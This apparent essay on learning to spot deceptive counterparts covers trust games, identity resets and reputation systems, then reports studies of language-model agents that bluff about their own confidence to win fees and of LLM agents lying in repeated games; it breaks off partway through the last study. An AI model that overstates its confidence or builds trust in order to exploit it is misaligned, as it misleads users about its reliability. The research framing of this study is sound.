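# Learning to avoid deceptive counterparts from outcome feedback, and what happens when they change identity

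## The setting: repeated dealings, feedback and names

Learning whom to avoid is a problem in game theory and decision theory. In each round, a learner decides whether to deal with a counterpart or believe what it reports, then sees something of how the dealing turned out and adjusts. Some counterparts are deceivers, who gain by misleading the learner. Outcome feedback, meaning whatever the learner sees about a finished dealing, is often its only evidence of which counterparts are deceivers. How useful that evidence is depends on when it arrives, what the deceiver does in the meantime, and whether the learner will recognise the deceiver next time. On an auction site or in a chat group, the learner meets an identity, such as a name or an account, and not the person who controls it.

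### Two games

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced what is now called the trust game. Two strangers get $10 each. The first may send any part of her money to the second, the experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the second then decides how much to return. If she sends everything, he holds $40 and can return half, so that each leaves with $20, or keep it all. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing.

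According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average over all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. As a group, the senders got back slightly less than they sent. This seems to be typical. Ashraf (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that put the return to trust in such experiments at around zero. Sending money to everyone therefore earns about nothing, but sending it only to the people who return it would earn a good deal. Learning who those people are is useful provided that the players meet again and can tell one another apart, but in the original experiment they met once, anonymously.

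In the sender-receiver game, one player knows a fact and reports it, truthfully or not, and the other must act on the report. *On Lies and Hard Truths* (Behnk and Reuben, 2021) describes the version Uri Gneezy published in 2005. The receiver chooses between two options, one better for the sender and the other better for the receiver, and knows nothing about the payoffs beyond the sender's message. A lying sender writes that option B will earn the receiver more than option A when the opposite is true. Behnk and Reuben's own version has ten options. One pays both players €10, one pays the sender up to €17 and the receiver €3, and the other eight pay the receiver nothing. They chose these numbers so that nearly every receiver would follow the message, since a blind pick would most likely earn nothing.

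*Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* explains that standard game theory treats messages as cheap talk and disregards them if a liar faces no sanction and has no reputation to lose. When dealings are repeated, the receiver can punish a liar by no longer listening, but only if it finds out about the lie.

### What the learner gets to see

Learning is easiest when the learner gets feedback on every round, whether or not it took the risk. Advice often works this way. Someone who ignores a forecast of rain still sees whether it rains, and can judge the forecaster without having to rely on the forecast.

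The trust game gives less feedback. A first player who sends nothing never learns what the other would have returned. This feedback is selective, meaning that the learner gets it only after choosing to deal. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, used the same restriction in a laboratory market where buyers played the trust game with changing sellers and could rate them afterwards only if they had sent something. Under selective feedback, a learner that trusts too much will lose money and notice, but one that trusts too little sees nothing that could correct its mistake.

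Feedback can also come late or fail to expose a lie. In one of Behnk and Reuben's treatments, receivers knew which payoffs were on offer but not which option carried which, and a receiver who got a false message discovered this only when she learned her earnings. In their other treatments, receivers did not know the payoffs. The lying message correctly told the receiver she would earn €3 but falsely called this the best payoff on offer. A receiver who then earned €3 had no reason to suspect a lie, because she could not see what she had missed. Behnk (2017) varied disclosure directly, so that some receivers always found out whether their sender had been honest, while others found out only with some probability.

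Feedback can also be noisy. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model well-meaning players who occasionally do harm by accident, because they type the wrong key or have an unstable network connection. To the other player, this looks like cheating. Real cheating can also go unrecognized. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, study file-sharing networks, in which users fetch files directly from one another. A user can ignore a request for a file he has, and the requester cannot tell who refused, or whether anyone did.

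The learner keeps a record, the stored history that it attaches to an identity. It may hold the record privately or share it with others as ratings. Shared ratings give it much more experience to learn from, but they have gaps of their own. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, note that people may not bother to leave feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. Wibral cites an estimate that up to 21% of eBay buyers were mildly or very dissatisfied, far more than the share who left bad ratings, and mentions fear of a retaliatory rating as one reason for the difference.

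### Deceivers and the names they use

The simplest deceiver cheats in every dealing. Feldman and colleagues simulate such users, labelled "100% Defect", and find that they quickly displace cooperative users when there is no countermeasure. Any learner that gets feedback and can recognise the same deceiver from one dealing to the next will learn that he cheats.

Other deceivers first build trust and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail recount an attempt by three men to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings because they had rated each other favourably and had made honest sales beforehand. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through, but the ratings had not revealed the fraud. Feldman and colleagues use "traitor" for a player who changes behaviour while keeping the same identity.

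A deceiver can also escape a bad record through an identity reset, which computer scientists call whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper report about a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and won sympathy with invented troubles. When the group discovered the deception, it drove her out. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was driven out again, and joined another. A deceiver can combine the methods by building trust under one name, exploiting it, and starting over under a new one.

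Resets work because a record is attached to a name, and a person can take a new name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, other players cannot tell a player who has taken a new name from a true entrant, because both are newcomers, meaning identities with no record. At the time of their paper, eBay carried old comments over when a user changed names, but anyone could leave those comments behind by registering again with a new email address.

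The link between name and controller can fail in other ways. One controller may run several names at once and pass them off as separate parties. These names are called Sybil identities, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A name may also keep its good record while its controller changes. Feldman and colleagues point out that an apparent traitor may be an honest user whose account someone has hijacked.

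### A worked example

An example with illustrative figures shows how much names matter to the learner. The learner gains 0.5 units from an honest dealing, loses 1 unit from a dishonest one, and gains nothing if it refuses to deal. If it puts the chance of honesty at p, its expected gain from dealing is 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1. This is positive only when p is above 2/3, so the learner deals only then.

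The learner also needs a rule for turning experience into p. Jøsang and Ismail use the beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. They set its first parameter, α, to the number of good experiences plus one and its second, β, to the number of bad experiences plus one. They then estimate the chance that the next experience will be good as α/(α + β). With no experience, this gives Beta(1,1) and a chance of 1/2. The learner here starts out more trusting, with Beta(5,1), as if it had already had four good dealings and no bad ones, so it first puts the chance of honesty at 5/6. Each honest dealing then adds one to α, and each dishonest one adds one to β.

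Now let it meet a deceiver who cheats every time and keeps his name.

| Losses so far | Belief | Chance of honesty | Expected result of dealing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(5,1) | 5/6 (0.83) | +0.25 | deal |
| 1 | Beta(5,2) | 5/7 (0.71) | +0.07 | deal |
| 2 | Beta(5,3) | 5/8 (0.63) | −0.06 | refuse |

The learner stops dealing with this deceiver after two losses, having lost 2 units. If every result reaches the learner three rounds late, it deals five times before it finds out about the second loss, and loses 5 units. With noisy feedback, it may also drop an honest seller whose first two parcels went astray. It will not discover this mistake, because selective feedback shows it results only from sellers it deals with.

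Suppose a deceiver builds trust first by behaving honestly for fifteen rounds. The learner's belief rises to Beta(20,1), and nine dishonest rounds then bring it down to Beta(20,10), where the chance of honesty is exactly 2/3 and the learner stops. The learner gained 7.5 units in the honest rounds and lost 9 in the dishonest ones, so it ends 1.5 units worse off, slightly better than against the plain cheat. As long as every dealing is the same size, the deceiver gains nothing extra by building trust first, since each honest round gives the learner 0.5 units and allows the deceiver only half a dishonest round more. The men with the painting instead planned to follow small honest sales with one very large fraud.

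The example does show a weakness in the learner's arithmetic, though. After five dishonest rounds in a row, the learner still estimates the chance of honesty at 20/26, or 0.77. This happens because the beta model assumes that each counterpart's probability of behaving well never changes (ElSalamouny, 2009), so it doesn't account for a deceiver who starts out honest and then turns.

An identity reset does far more damage. Suppose the deceiver cheats every time and takes a new name whenever the learner drops him, and the learner gives every new name the same starting belief, Beta(5,1). The deceiver can then cheat twice under each name before the learner drops him. Over twenty rounds he uses ten names and the learner loses 20 units, one in every round, compared with 2 if he had kept one name. The learner correctly concludes that each name belongs to a cheat, but this doesn't protect it in the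 next round because the deceiver has already changed names.

The obvious fix is for the learner to keep one belief for all new names, so that a loss to any of them counts against the next. It starts again at Beta(5,1), loses twice, and at Beta(5,3) refuses every newcomer from then on. The deceiver's new names no longer help him, but the learner also turns away honest newcomers and gives up 0.5 units with each dealing it refuses. If the deceiver comes first and plays his twenty rounds, pooling saves 18 units, which is what 36 honest dealings would have earned. Pooling therefore leaves the learner better off if it refuses fewer than 36 honest dealings, and worse off if it refuses more.

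The pooled learner is also stuck. Seeing two newcomers behave honestly would raise its belief to Beta(7,3), above the threshold, but under selective feedback it sees only the newcomers it deals with, and it deals with none. It might do better to risk an occasional loss to learn how newcomers behave, but the rule in this example does not account for later rounds.

Learning how a particular counterpart behaves requires that the name stay with the same controller. Knowledge of how newcomers behave as a class still applies after any number of name changes, but it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick describe a case, again from a newspaper report, in which a girl who said she was 15 deceived an online group of some 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they had premature babies,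 and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

Feldman and colleagues propose a policy towards strangers in file-sharing networks that adapts to how earlier strangers behaved. This is close to the pooled belief, and they report that it nearly eliminated whitewashing in their simulations. Friedman and Resnick are less hopeful about communities in general. They prove that when new names are free and players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than one in which everybody distrusts newcomers.

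## People told each round whether their adviser was right

In the simplest experiments, people learn after every round whether their adviser was right. The adviser keeps one name and has the same chance of being right each round, rather than choosing when to lie. People rely less on an adviser who keeps being wrong, but many still follow him more often than his record seems to justify. It is harder than it seems to tell whether this is a mistake.

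### A chatbot that is always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments based on one task. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. The experimenters gave it an answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

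In the first four rounds, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed adviser did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. The adviser agreed with the participant's answer in two of these rounds and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth round it always disagreed, and the experimenters recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 95% switched after a helpful record, 80% after a mixed one, and 61% after an unhelpful one, in which the adviser had been wrong all four times. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful groups was statistically clear, but the mixed group did not differ reliably from either on this measure. Even the 61% was higher than the 40% average the researchers calculated for switching by chance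 on these questions. They assumed that someone with no confidence in her answer would switch half the time and someone who was certain would never switch.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but without feedback, and the effect of the record disappeared. In each of the three groups, 88% to 90% switched.

These two groups took part at different times, so the third experiment assigned feedback at random among 420 students. It also made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" naming one answer as correct.

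| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, student unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, student unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, student confident | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: conversation, student confident | no | 38% | 48% |
| 3: hint, student confident | yes | 25% | 6% |
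| 3: hint, student confident | no | 19% | 16% |

Neither of the no-feedback differences in the third experiment was significant, including the odd one in which the unhelpful chatbot did better. With feedback, 21% of students still gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of to follow the unhelpful chatbot, which they had just seen fail four times. This was the only result for conversations in the first three experiments that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. However, chance for such confident students was about 3%, and the test only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067) in a group of roughly fifty. It seems safer to conclude that confidence and feedback together greatly reduced reliance than that they removed it.

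Even without feedback, students were more likely to reject the chatbot's false claims than its true ones. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with a student who got no feedback, it changed the student's mind 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 48% of the time if it argued for a falsehood. But the students who had resisted false claims trusted the chatbot no less in the fifth round.

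Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge advisers without being told who was right. Jones and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because of the form of the advice. In one earlier study, people guessed the dates of historical events, and they could have recognized an adviser as unreliable if he dated the US Constitution to 1450. A choice between two answers gives no such clue, and a fluent argument may make a bad answer sound plausible.

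People may also have to pay for feedback. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs with help from an adviser who was either right or wrong five times in a row. When participants saw the true weights, they rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility. In a second study, where feedback was unavailable or had a price, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying data on his performance. People are therefore more likely to believe a deceiver who sounds confident, and less likely to check his record.

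### Persuasion and the value of the cue

The hints separate two reasons for following the chatbot. The learner may be convinced by its arguments, or may have found that its answer is a good cue to the correct one, without caring about the reasons behind it.

With feedback, a good record instead of a bad one raised switching from 21% to 67% in conversations and from 6% to 25% for hints. The first increase is much larger in percentage points, but the different starting rates make percentages awkward to compare. The odds of switching were multiplied by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 for hints. The researchers had predicted that the record would matter more in conversation, but they found no significant evidence of this on their main measure. On the secondary measure, the change in confidence, the record did matter more in conversation, but only just significantly (p = 0.049).

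The simplest reading is that conversation and track record each added to the chatbot's influence separately. Conversation made people more willing to switch whatever the record, and they used the record to judge how good the cue was. With around fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra effect of conversation on trust. The comparison is still useful for thinking about deceivers, because the chatbot that had always been wrong but could argue persuaded 21% of confident students, nearly as many as the 25% who followed a bare hint with a perfect record.

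In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or another participant. Everyone got feedback, and the advisers' records were either perfect or mixed. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people were only tracking the value of a cue, a perfect record should have helped both kinds of adviser. Jones and colleagues think the human advisers' poor explanations may have undermined their record. Even when defending the true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One argued that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A learner who hears reasons like that may reasonably suspect that the adviser was right by luck.

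### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice and, in a further study, how much they would pay for it. People gave more weight to their own opinions than to the advice. They formed a view of each adviser quickly but revised it asymmetrically, from which Yaniv and Kleinberger inferred that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

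The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. In the fourth, GPT-5 won 83% of its first-round disagreements, before participants knew its record, so a perfect record had little room to raise that figure. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, but it may also rise somewhat. The first-round figure is too high a baseline for the fifth round, because most first-round claims were true and only half of the fifth-round claims were. In an analysis that corrected for this difference but was not planned in advance, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%.

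People could show this asymmetry without giving bad news too much weight. The learner with a starting belief of Beta(5,1), who puts the chance of honesty at 5/6, shows it while following the rules of probability exactly. One good experience raises the estimate from 0.833 to 0.857, while one bad experience lowers it from 0.833 to 0.714, a change five times as large. A learner who started at one half, with Beta(1,1), would move equally far in both directions. To show that people overreact to an adviser's errors, an experiment would have to start them near one half, or measure their starting beliefs and adjust for them.

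There is also evidence that people react too little to errors. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki (2017) showed 26 people three financial advisers who predicted whether a stock would rise or fall and were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants saw each adviser 36 times, bet each time on whether his next prediction would be correct, and then saw the result. They bet on the best adviser 84% of the time, the worst 23% of the time, and the one who did no better than chance 67% of the time.

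Leong and Zaki fitted two models to these bets, both of which assume that people start with some expectation about the advisers and update it after every result. In the first, people update by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. In the second, they give less weight to results that contradict their current opinion, so they treat a trusted adviser's error as partly bad luck. The average starting estimate of accuracy was around 60% in both models. The second model described 19 of the 26 participants better, though its average advantage was modest. Over a long run, the Bayesian model predicts that people stop favouring the 50% adviser after about 20 rounds, whereas the second predicts that they continue to favour him.

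This need not contradict Yaniv and Kleinberger. An adviser who is usually wrong makes too many errors for people to explain away, and participants did detect the adviser who was right 25% of the time. An adviser who is right about half the time benefits because his successes keep confirming people's good opinion of him, while his failures barely lower it. This suggests that occasional honesty may help a deceiver even when it follows no plan.

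### Mistake or slow learning

Whether it is reasonable to follow an adviser who has been wrong four times out of four depends on what a person believed beforehand and how sure she is of her own answer. By a rough calculation, the chance figure of 40% in the first experiment implies that a typical participant gave her own answer a 60% chance of being right. If the adviser's errors are independent of hers, she should switch to his answer only if she thinks he is right more than 60% of the time.

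A participant who starts from Beta(5,1) puts the adviser's accuracy at 5/6. After four errors she is at Beta(5,5), which lowers her estimate to 50%, and she should keep her own answer. A second participant also starts at 5/6, but with Beta(20,4), as if she had already seen 19 good answers and 3 bad ones. After four errors her estimate is 20/28, or 71%, and she should still switch to the adviser's answer. Someone who had used chatbots for a year and found them mostly right might well start with a similar prior. Over four rounds, the second participant's choices would look the same as those of someone who is ignoring the evidence.

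The confident students in the third experiment look harder to excuse, although their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. With 95% confidence in their own answers, they should have switched only for an adviser who was right about 97% of the time, and hardly anyone could believe this after seeing the adviser fail four times. But across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The design also ensured that two of each student's first four answers were wrong, even though the student had been confident in them. Students given feedback therefore learned that both they and the adviser were unreliable. The arguments complicate this further, because it can be sensible to accept a good argument from a bad source.

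One result points towards error. After the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful chatbot's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them had just followed it. Their beliefs seem to have changed more than their behaviour, which slow learning would not explain. The ratings came after the fifth round's feedback, so they don't show exactly what students believed when they chose. Also, no money depended on their answers, so they may not have bothered to act on their doubts.

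To separate the explanations, researchers could ask people how accurate they expect an adviser to be before the first round and after each result, then compare the changes with those given by Bayes' rule. They could also pay for correct answers and give hints without arguments, to rule out indifference and clever arguments as reasons for people's choices. Most importantly, they could run more rounds, because slow learners, unlike biased ones, eventually catch up.

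In an experiment by Leong and Zaki, participants spent 36 rounds betting on or against each adviser, then predicted a stock themselves with the advisers' recommendations in front of them. They followed the adviser who was right half the time in 68% of their predictions. In the earlier rounds, betting on him had done no worse on average than betting against him. Following him now lost them money, because the stock's recent movements were a better guide. In a second experiment, Leong and Zaki gave two equally useless advisers false ratings of three stars and two stars. Over 28 rounds with each adviser, all with feedback, participants bet on the three-star adviser 76% of the time and on the two-star adviser 42% of the time. Shared ratings can thus distort what people learn from their own experience. In a third experiment, real participants supplied the ratings, and the next group became even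 more overoptimistic than they were.

Most people seem to miss the opportunity to use an adviser who is always wrong. On a two-choice question, he is as informative as one who is always right, because the learner can do the opposite of what he says. Doing the opposite makes sense only if she thinks he is misleading her on purpose. A merely ignorant adviser would be right half the time, and would be wrong four times in a row only once in sixteen. In the first experiment, students rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for the unhelpful chatbot's false statements.

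In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people far longer to discover such a reversal. Their 200 participants spent 50 rounds judging whether an AI's answer was correct, using only the confidence it reported, and got immediate feedback. For one group, the experimenters reversed the signal, so that high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. This group's accuracy rose from 42% in the first ten rounds, which is worse than guessing, to 69% in the last ten. A five-round experiment would have missed nearly all of this learning. But 44% of the group still scored 60% or lower over the last twenty rounds, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the groups with an ordinary or exaggerated signal.

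Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to each person's choices to see why some people learned that the adviser's high confidence meant a wrong answer and others didn't. Both groups started out expecting high confidence to mean a correct answer. Those who learned the reversal adjusted much faster after each result and came to treat high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. The others had, on average, stopped using the adviser's confidence. Ignoring it would be enough to protect them from a deceiver, but they gave up the information in his consistently reversed confidence.

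## Deceivers who are honest until the stakes rise

In those experiments, the experimenters fixed how often the advisers were right. A deceiver who chooses when to lie is harder to learn about, because each honest round improves the learner's opinion of him and he can wait to lie until that opinion is worth exploiting.

### What ten honest rounds buy

In the opening example, the learner earns 5 units over ten honest rounds, and its belief moves from Beta(5,1) to Beta(15,1). The deceiver then starts to cheat. After six losses the learner's estimate is 15/22, or 0.68, still just above its threshold of 2/3. After the seventh the estimate is 15/23, or 0.65, and the learner stops. It has gained 5 units and lost 7, for a net loss of 2, the same as it would have lost to a deceiver who cheated from the start.

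When the stakes are equal, as before, a deceiver gains nothing extra by building trust first. If he waits to cheat until the stakes are larger, he takes more than he gave while he was honest. The learner's threshold stays the same because possible gains and losses grow in proportion.

| Stakes in the cheating rounds | Learner's result if he cheats at once (2 losses) | Learner's result if he is honest for ten rounds first (7 losses) |
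|---|---|---|
| same as before | −2 | −2 |
| twice as high | −4 | −9 |
| ten times as high | −20 | −65 |

The learner mistakenly treats honesty in small dealings as evidence about large ones and counts a loss of 10 units as no worse than a loss of 1. If it instead weighted each experience by the stakes, one tenfold loss would take it from Beta(15,1) to Beta(15,11), where the estimated chance of honesty is 0.58, and it would stop with a net loss of only 5 units. This helps against a deceiver who needs several large frauds, but not against one who needs only one, like the men with the painting. Some learning algorithms don't assume a fixed chance of honesty, and they limit the damage even from opponents who adapt.

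### Friend or enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed the problem as a game between two players who both think ahead. A receiver must decide whether to trust a sender without knowing if he is a friend, who wants her to do well, or an enemy, who benefits from her mistakes. Telling her that he is a friend achieves nothing, since an enemy would say the same. He can become credible only by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information.

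Bayes' rule shows how quickly true reports build trust. Let q be the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend, and t the chance that an enemy would tell the truth in a given round. A friend always tells the truth, so after one true report her belief rises to q/(q + (1 − q)t). If she starts at 20% and thinks that enemies tell the truth half the time, four true reports raise her belief to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%.

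A single lie takes a counterpart's credibility to zero, because friends never lie. This is much harsher than the beta learner, which tolerated seven losses because it allows for honest counterparts who sometimes produce bad outcomes. An enemy can exploit his credibility only once, unless he can erase the record afterwards, as some sellers do after exploiting a good rating.

The deceiver gains little by lying about a small matter, and the lie ends his influence. A true report helps the receiver, which the deceiver dislikes, but it keeps his credibility for a round in which more is at stake. He stays honest as long as he expects to gain more by lying in such a round than by lying now, and he lies when it arrives. Until then the receiver benefits from his honesty, which is why Sobel's theory can also explain long-term arrangements that no contract enforces.

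The receiver can work this out too, which limits what the enemy can achieve. If she expects every enemy to be honest until the important round, then t is 1, a true report is equally likely from a friend and an enemy, and her belief stays at 20% however many true reports she gets. Honesty raises a sender's credibility only to the extent that some enemies would already have lied. If receivers reason this way, some enemies must lie early for the others to gain anything by waiting.

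Economists have since applied the idea to firms that build a reputation for quality and to financial and political advisers. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study how to manage a source of secret intelligence. They note that in the equilibria of such models, deceivers typically build trust before they exploit it.

### An experiment with one round that counts for more

During the Second World War, German forces gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. At first they used it to send accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still believe the network when a false message could do the most harm. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) uses this case to introduce a laboratory version of Sobel's game. Its other example is a waiter who advised the first guest at a large table to order a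 cheaper starter, and later recommended the most expensive wine.

In each of twenty rounds, a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it to the sender, who reported it truthfully or falsely. The receiver then chose any number between 0 and 1. She earned 100 points minus a penalty that grew with the square of her distance from the truth, and a human sender earned the points she lost. She could guarantee herself 75 points by choosing 0.5. Whatever number she chose, she learned after each round whether the report had been true, so the feedback was not selective. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

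In each of ten sessions, ten receivers faced eight human senders and two computers that always told the truth. Each receiver played five games, with a new pairing each time, for a total of 500 games. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a truthful computer and that human senders lied in about half of their twenty reports. The software enforced this rate by giving each human sender a limited stock of true and false messages. The experimenters did not tell receivers that human senders profited when receivers made mistakes.

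Ettinger and Jehiel first worked out what would happen if all players reasoned perfectly and knew that the others did too. The game then has a single sequential equilibrium, a standard solution for games in which players revise their beliefs as they go. A human sender has a 48% chance of lying in the first round. If he has not yet lied, the chance is 46% in the second round, 39% in the third, 20% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. Only about 14% of human senders tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth, when the stakes rise. Waiting until then earns a sender about 238 points over the first five rounds, the same as lying at once. If more senders waited, receivers would distrust the fifth report and waiting would earn fewer points.

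In the laboratory, 28% of human senders built trust for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the predicted share. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied earlier earned 292. Sender and receiver divide 900 points in these rounds, so receivers earned about 539 against senders who waited until the fifth round to lie and about 608 against those who lied earlier. They would have earned 675 by ignoring every report and choosing 0.5. Receivers did better with the truthful computers, but even a full 900 points from every computer would have brought their average over all pairings to only about 650, still below 675.

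Once receivers had seen a sender lie, they chose a number 0.475 away from the report on average, which is close to ignoring it. With senders who had not yet lied, the average distance was 0.33 in the first round and slightly more than 0.285 in the fifth, so it did not increase for the round that mattered most. Out of 100 pairings, 20 were with a computer and about 22 with a human who built trust and then lied, so after four true reports the fifth was false about half the time. Receivers were therefore much too trusting in the fifth round, although they tended to be too cautious in the less important ones.

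### Coarse receivers or rational ones

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by assuming that most people reason in coarse categories. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time overall, and she assumes that the chance of a human lying is one half in every round, whatever has happened before. This is the calculation above with t at one half. Four true reports raise her estimate of the chance that she is facing a computer from 20% to 80%, so she puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%. Coarse senders don't see that their reports affect how receivers treat them later, and they lie at random.

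The remaining players reason correctly and know that many others do not. The senders among them always use the build-then-lie tactic. The receivers among them act like coarse receivers for four rounds, to hide that they are wary, and then ignore the fifth report. The table shows each account's predicted distance from the report for a receiver who has seen no lie.

| Round | All players fully rational | Coarse receiver | Rational receiver among mostly coarse players |
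|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Ettinger and Jehiel set the share of rational players at one quarter to match the 28% of senders who used the tactic, so that match doesn't support their account, but other results do. Among receivers who saw no lie in the first four rounds, 57% (the trusting group) trusted the sender steadily more through the fifth round. Another 24% (the cautious group) trusted him more until the fourth round and then trusted him less. Over the five rounds, the cautious group's expected earnings were 695 points and the trusting group's were 615, a difference of 79, close to the 80 that the theory predicts. Although the trusting receivers had seen only true reports for four rounds, they did worse than they would have by ignoring every report.

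The fully rational account also predicts that the share of senders who build trust and then lie will fall to 7.5% with half as many truthful computers, and rise to 18% with a fifth round that counts ten times as much. In the experiment, the share stayed roughly the same in both cases, as the coarse account predicts. If receivers were anticipating the tactic, it is also hard to see why it earned more than the others.

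Those who think receivers are rational can object that the design encouraged coarse reasoning. Receivers were told the overall rate of lying but not the senders' payoffs, and a receiver cannot work out when a sender will want to lie without knowing what he gains from it. Ettinger and Jehiel accept that hiding the payoffs makes the equilibrium less plausible, so they ran four more sessions in which receivers knew them. Behaviour was roughly the same in the first two games, though some learning appeared after that. The similar early behaviour weakens the objection, but the later learning suggests that inexperience explains some of the credulity. Because receivers met a new sender in each game, they must have been learning about senders in general. A fifth of the receivers also fitted neither pattern, so the division into two types is at best an approximation.

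### A language model with a reputation to protect

An AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task faces a similar choice. It can overstate its confidence to get the fee now, but if it fails, it may lose later fees. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this over two rounds. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user either pays it to try or does the work herself, which costs more but never fails. She is unsure how honest and how able the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

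An honest agent can fail at a task it expected to manage, so a failure here is weaker evidence than a lie is in Ettinger and Jehiel's game. Arghal and colleagues prove that this prevents honest reporting from being an equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and the agent could bluff without risk.

How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If a failure would end her trust but a success would not, the agent compares the present fee with the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. When the present fee matters enough, it bluffs on every hard task. Otherwise it bluffs on only some of them, and more often the more the user trusts it, because she is then more willing to excuse a failure. As in Sobel's game, credibility makes the deception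 possible, but this agent sometimes keeps its credibility after deceiving the user.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that it could not mislead the user by misjudging its own ability. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee to create 100 situations. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

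The agent was still less deceptive than the theory predicts for one that maximises its fees. Where bluffing on every hard task was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72% of the time. It expected the user to accept a confident report 68% of the time, when she would always have accepted it. It bluffed more once the present fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But it did the same when its reputation was safe, even though it then had no reason to hold back when the fee mattered less.

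In a version with real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. It was already overconfident outside the game, where its stated confidence averaged 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, this gap doubled. When it gave a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose from the model's reporting in the first set-up. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 70% of that loss remains even if she knows exactly how often the model bluffs and responds as well as she can, because she can discount confident reports but can't tell which of them are true. They did the calculation for a theoretical user who follows Bayes' rule, so it doesn't show whether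 a language model receiving the reports would learn to protect itself.

### Language models that others exploit

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, come closer to that question. They had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6, and repeated every condition twenty times. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated each of the others from 1 (certain to break its word) to 5 (reliably kept its word). These ratings went into its instructions for the next round.

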